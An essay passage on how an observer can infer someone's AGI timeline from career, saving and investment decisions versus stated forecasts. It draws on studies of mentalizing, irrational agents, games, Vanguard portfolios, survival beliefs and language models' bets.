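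The student can start a doctorate or accept a job worth 7. Suppose the observer thinks that she gives AGI either a 10% or a 50% chance of arriving before she finishes, and that she values the finished degree at either 10 or 16. The observer considers the four combinations equally likely, sets β at 1, and then sees her enrol.

| Her credence in AGI before she finishes | Value of the degree | Chance that she would enrol | Observer's new probability |
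|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 88% | 32% |
| 10% | 16 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 50% | 10 | 12% | 4% |
| 50% | 16 | 73% | 27% |

Her enrolment lowers the observer's probability that she has the higher credence from 50% to 31%. If the observer then learns that she loves research and values the degree at 16, the probability rises to 42%, because her enthusiasm helps to explain the enrolment. If her choices were more erratic, with a β of 0.2, the enrolment alone would have lowered the probability only to 40%.

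*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people reason about each other in this way. Its 16 participants watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. In one, he walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. The participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, though no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

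Across 73 scenarios, the model's inferences correlated with participants' judgments at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A crude rule based only on which way the triangle moved did almost as well on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62). When the researchers removed the effort of walking from their model, its correlation with the belief judgments fell to 0.10. The student's detour is informative because it takes effort, just as the bets and savings of people who expect AGI are informative because money is at stake.

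These correlations show that the model agrees with human observers, but they can't show that the observers are right, because a triangle has no beliefs. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the path made no sense for a rational walker.

### Goals or mistakes

Real people sometimes do take paths that make no sense. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about someone who may be irrational. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They then split the person into a reward function, which records what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together, and any reward function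 will fit that behaviour if paired with a suitable planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the natural remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three explanations are about as short as any can be, because each needs little more than a description of the person's behaviour. The first is that she wants nothing and acts by reflex. The second is that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, which is how Shah fitted a utility function to any behaviour. The third is that she hates doing what she does and always picks the worst option by her own standards. The explanation a friend would give, with ordinary wants and a few particular weaknesses, is longer. Another explanation of almost the same length as the friend's is that she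 wants the exact opposite and fails just as systematically to get it.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the friend's account is the shortest. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition here, so the result is not quite a strict proof.

This problem is worse than the rescaling of probabilities and utilities, where the observer could at least assume that the person maximised expected utility. If a woman saves nothing for retirement, she may expect AGI soon and be planning well, or she may expect it in fifty years and keep putting off the paperwork. Another decade without savings would fit both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and can't get these from behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often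 agree about who is being irrational. The observer could also ask the woman why she doesn't save, but her answer is also behaviour, and it helps only if the observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say.

### Moves in a game

In the laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and ask for beliefs directly. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had subjects play 14 two-player games in which each player picked one of three moves, and the two moves together determined what both players earned. Subjects also stated how likely they thought each of their opponent's moves was, so the researchers could calculate which move would earn a subject the most on average given those beliefs.

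On average, subjects failed to choose the best move given their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random would have missed it about two thirds of the time, so the subjects' moves were related to their stated beliefs, though less closely than theory requires. Careless errors don't fully explain the gap, because Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker still found the moves and beliefs inconsistent in a statistical model that allowed for noise. The subjects seemed to think harder about the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing a move.

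A forecaster may think about computing trends and benchmark results when someone asks her for a median date, but about interest rates when she chooses a mortgage. Her forecast and her choice of mortgage may then come from separate reasoning.

Asking people what they believe can also change the behaviour that the observer wants to compare with their answers. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker mostly found no such effect, but Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found one in a repeated game, in the early rounds and among players whose payoffs were very lopsided. Similarly, someone who has just told a journalist that AGI is five years away might then reconsider her pension plans.

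### Expectations and portfolios

The games were unfamiliar, and players formed their beliefs on the spot. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, instead studied people investing their own money. Every two months from February 2017 to June 2020, the investment firm Vanguard asked a sample of its American clients what return they expected from the stock market. The researchers matched 46,419 responses to the clients' accounts, which held more than half a million dollars on average.

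They compared the results with a standard model by the economist Robert Merton, in which an investor should hold this share of her money in stocks:

share = (expected return − safe return)/(γ × variance of returns)

γ measures an investor's dislike of risk. Stock returns have historically had a standard deviation of about 20%, or a variance of 0.04. If γ is 4, each extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share in stocks by 1/(4 × 0.04) = 6.25 points. If γ is 6, the increase should be about 4.2 points. Giglio and colleagues found an increase of about 0.7 points in the Vanguard accounts.

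Part of the gap comes from measurement error in the survey. People reported their expected returns both as a single figure and as probabilities for different ranges, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.49. Such noise makes any link with behaviour look weaker than it is. After using each measure to correct the other, the researchers estimated the response at 1.18 points, between a fifth and a little over a quarter of what the model prescribes.

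Risk aversion can't explain the rest of the weak response. Investors would need a risk aversion coefficient (γ) of about 36 to respond as weakly as the uncorrected estimate suggests, and even at 30 they would put only about 5% of their money in stocks, far less than they actually hold. Someone inferring a forecaster's timeline could use the same kind of check. If an unusual preference is supposed to explain one decision, it should show up in the forecaster's other decisions too.

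The response was stronger among clients who traded often, logged in often or felt confident in their answers. It was 1.76 points for those who traded the most and 0.74 for those who traded the least. The same person's holdings followed their beliefs more closely in an account where selling shares didn't trigger tax. Giglio and colleagues estimate that an attentive, confident client who traded often in such an account would respond about three times as strongly as the average client, which is close to what the standard model predicts.

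Changes in a person's expectations barely predicted when she would trade, but when she did trade, they helped predict whether she bought or sold, and how much. An account untouched for years may therefore reflect what its owner believed when she last looked at it. This is another reason for caution in inferring current beliefs from a researcher's decision long ago to stop paying into a pension.

### Expecting to die young

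The closest parallel to a timeline is a person's estimate of how long she will live, because both give a date after which she may have no use for her savings. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), in *YOLO*, asked about 4,500 Americans to estimate their chances of survival and compared the answers with official life tables. Young people were too pessimistic and old people too optimistic. In an example from an early version, a 28-year-old man with a 99.4% chance of surviving five more years estimates it at 92.8%, while a 68-year-old with a 71.4% chance of reaching 78 estimates it at 82.4%.

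The young man's answer implies a hazard rate of about 1.5% a year instead of 0.1%. If that rate stayed constant, his median remaining life would be about 46 years. In his own spending, he is like someone who expects AGI to make money useless and has a median of 46 years for its arrival. A person with a ten-year median has a hazard rate of 6.7% a year, so she should react several times as strongly. The comparison is imperfect because the man can leave his savings to his children, while extinction would leave nobody to inherit.

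People who were more optimistic about survival reported saving more. In an early version of their paper, with nearly 5,000 respondents, Heimer and colleagues compared people two standard deviations below average optimism with people two standard deviations above, a range that covers almost everyone. Across that range, the chance of saving around a tenth of income rose from 33% to 50%, and the chance of planning to leave savings alone for at least ten years rose from 22% to 44%. The link remained after controlling for age, income, education and financial literacy.

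This is good evidence that people's beliefs about dates are correlated with their decisions about money, but it doesn't show how fully people act on those beliefs. The respondents reported their own saving in broad categories, whereas the Vanguard study had account records. Heimer and colleagues are also cautious about cause and effect.

Their best-known figure, that the average person reaches retirement with 26% less saved than she should have, comes from a simulation in which people act fully on their mistaken beliefs. According to the published abstract, a model that uses those beliefs fits data on actual consumption 88% better than one that uses the official survival rates. That suggests people act on their beliefs to some extent, though a model with a weaker response might fit the data even better.

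### Language models that bet

Researchers can ask a language model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer influences the other. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this with nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases each from kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the forecasting of social science experiments. For each case, a model gave one numerical probability and two graded judgments, and made thirteen decisions, some of them bets.

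For the best models, the single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the choice as a bet, even when the payoffs were equivalent. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that models' decisions in four medical tasks contained some information about the patients' true condition that their stated probabilities left out, but not much for the strongest models.

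These models did not have to pay taxes, impress colleagues or abandon an earlier plan, so their decisions can follow their stated probabilities much more closely than a person's career follows her timeline. This difference does not by itself show that the person is insincere.

### What a weak response hides

Suppose most people in a field give early AGI a probability of p₀, and that a research group gives it a probability of p. The group moves its plan away from the usual one by only a fraction *f* of what theory prescribes. A reader who assumes a full response will infer a credence of

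p₀ + *f*(p − p₀)

Suppose the usual credence in early AGI is 30%, leverage is equal in early and late futures, and returns are logarithmic, so that the share of effort a group devotes to early AGI should equal its credence in it. Suppose also that each group moves only a quarter of the way from 30% to its own credence. A group with a credence of 70% will then devote 40% of its effort to early AGI, and a group with a credence of 10% will devote 25%. A reader who takes both plans at face value will think the groups disagree by 15 percentage points, when they disagree by 60.

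Weak responses therefore make everyone look more conventional than they are, but conventions differ between places. At an organisation where the usual credence is 70%, a sceptic with a credence of 30% would plan as though their credence were 60%. The reader would infer too early a date from the sceptic's plan and too late a date from the first group's.

An observer who knows *f* can divide by it, but nobody has measured it for plans about AGI. The Vanguard figures suggest that it differs a lot between people. If *f* is between 0.2 and 0.5, a plan 10 points away from the usual one implies a belief 20 to 50 points away, so the first group's credence could be anything from 50% to 80%. Dividing by *f* also enlarges any mistake. If the group devoted an extra 5 points of effort to early AGI only because a funder had asked it to, the observer's estimate would be 10 to 25 points too high.

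Losses from switching have a similar effect on a choice between two options. The student who values a finished doctorate at 10 should enrol only if she gives AGI less than a 30% chance of arriving first. Suppose that once she has started, the lost work and embarrassment of leaving would reduce the job's value to her from 7 to 5. She should then stay unless she puts that chance above 50%, so staying is weaker evidence about her beliefs than enrolling was.

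### Habit, cost, company and doubt

Dividing by *f* is the right correction only for some causes of a weak response. Habit, cost and social pressure all keep people from acting on what they believe. Social pressure could explain, for example, why someone who expects AGI in five years still contributes to the same pension as her brother.

A weak response means something different when forecasters don't fully believe their own numbers. Suppose the head of the first research group gets 70% from her own model of AI progress, but gives that figure a weight of only one quarter and the usual 30% a weight of three quarters. Her considered credence is then 40%, so she should devote 40% of her effort to early AGI, and she does. An observer who divided her 10-point departure from the usual 30% by 0.25 would get back to 70%, a number she doesn't fully believe. In the Vanguard study, too, some of the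 weak response among clients with little confidence in their answers may have been reasonable.

The observer can look for a new decision that is cheap and private. If habit or cost was holding the head of the group back, she is likely to plan a new programme, which has no existing staff to move, around a figure close to 70%. If she doubts her own model, she is likely to plan the new programme around 40% too. The observer could also ask her which figure she would use to advise a friend, since many people give their model's output when asked for a forecast.

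### When to believe the forecast and when the conduct

A person's stated forecast is usually better evidence of her timeline than her career choices are, if she has thought about the question, defines AGI and has nothing to gain by shading the answer. Her career also depends on leverage, money, habit and her colleagues' choices, and an observer would have to estimate the effect of each to infer a date from it. The forecast still needs checking, because investors' two answers to the same question agreed poorly. An observer could ask for a median year and, some time later, for the chance of AGI by 2035, and see whether one distribution fits both answers.

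Yudkowsky thought his spoken probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. The experiments with games suggest the opposite, since subjects reasoned more deeply when they stated beliefs than when they acted. But the subjects had just learned the rules of a small game, and someone who has thought about AI for twenty years may have intuitions that they lacked. Neither Yudkowsky's view nor the experiments show whose dates are accurate.

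Conduct is better evidence than statements when speakers risk little by what they say and benefit from saying it. A fundraiser may gain by making AGI sound close, and a company executive may gain by making it sound close when talking to investors and distant when talking to regulators. Conduct is also the natural guide to what a person will do next, whatever timeline she states.

Of the costly decisions that depend on the date, the most useful are recent ones the person had to make anyway. Suppose a founder says AGI is three years away, and her office lease runs out this month, so she has to choose a new term. If she pays extra for the right to leave after three years, her choice is evidence that she believes her forecast. If she signs for ten years at the ordinary rent, the observer should find out how easily she could sublet before concluding that she doesn't believe it.
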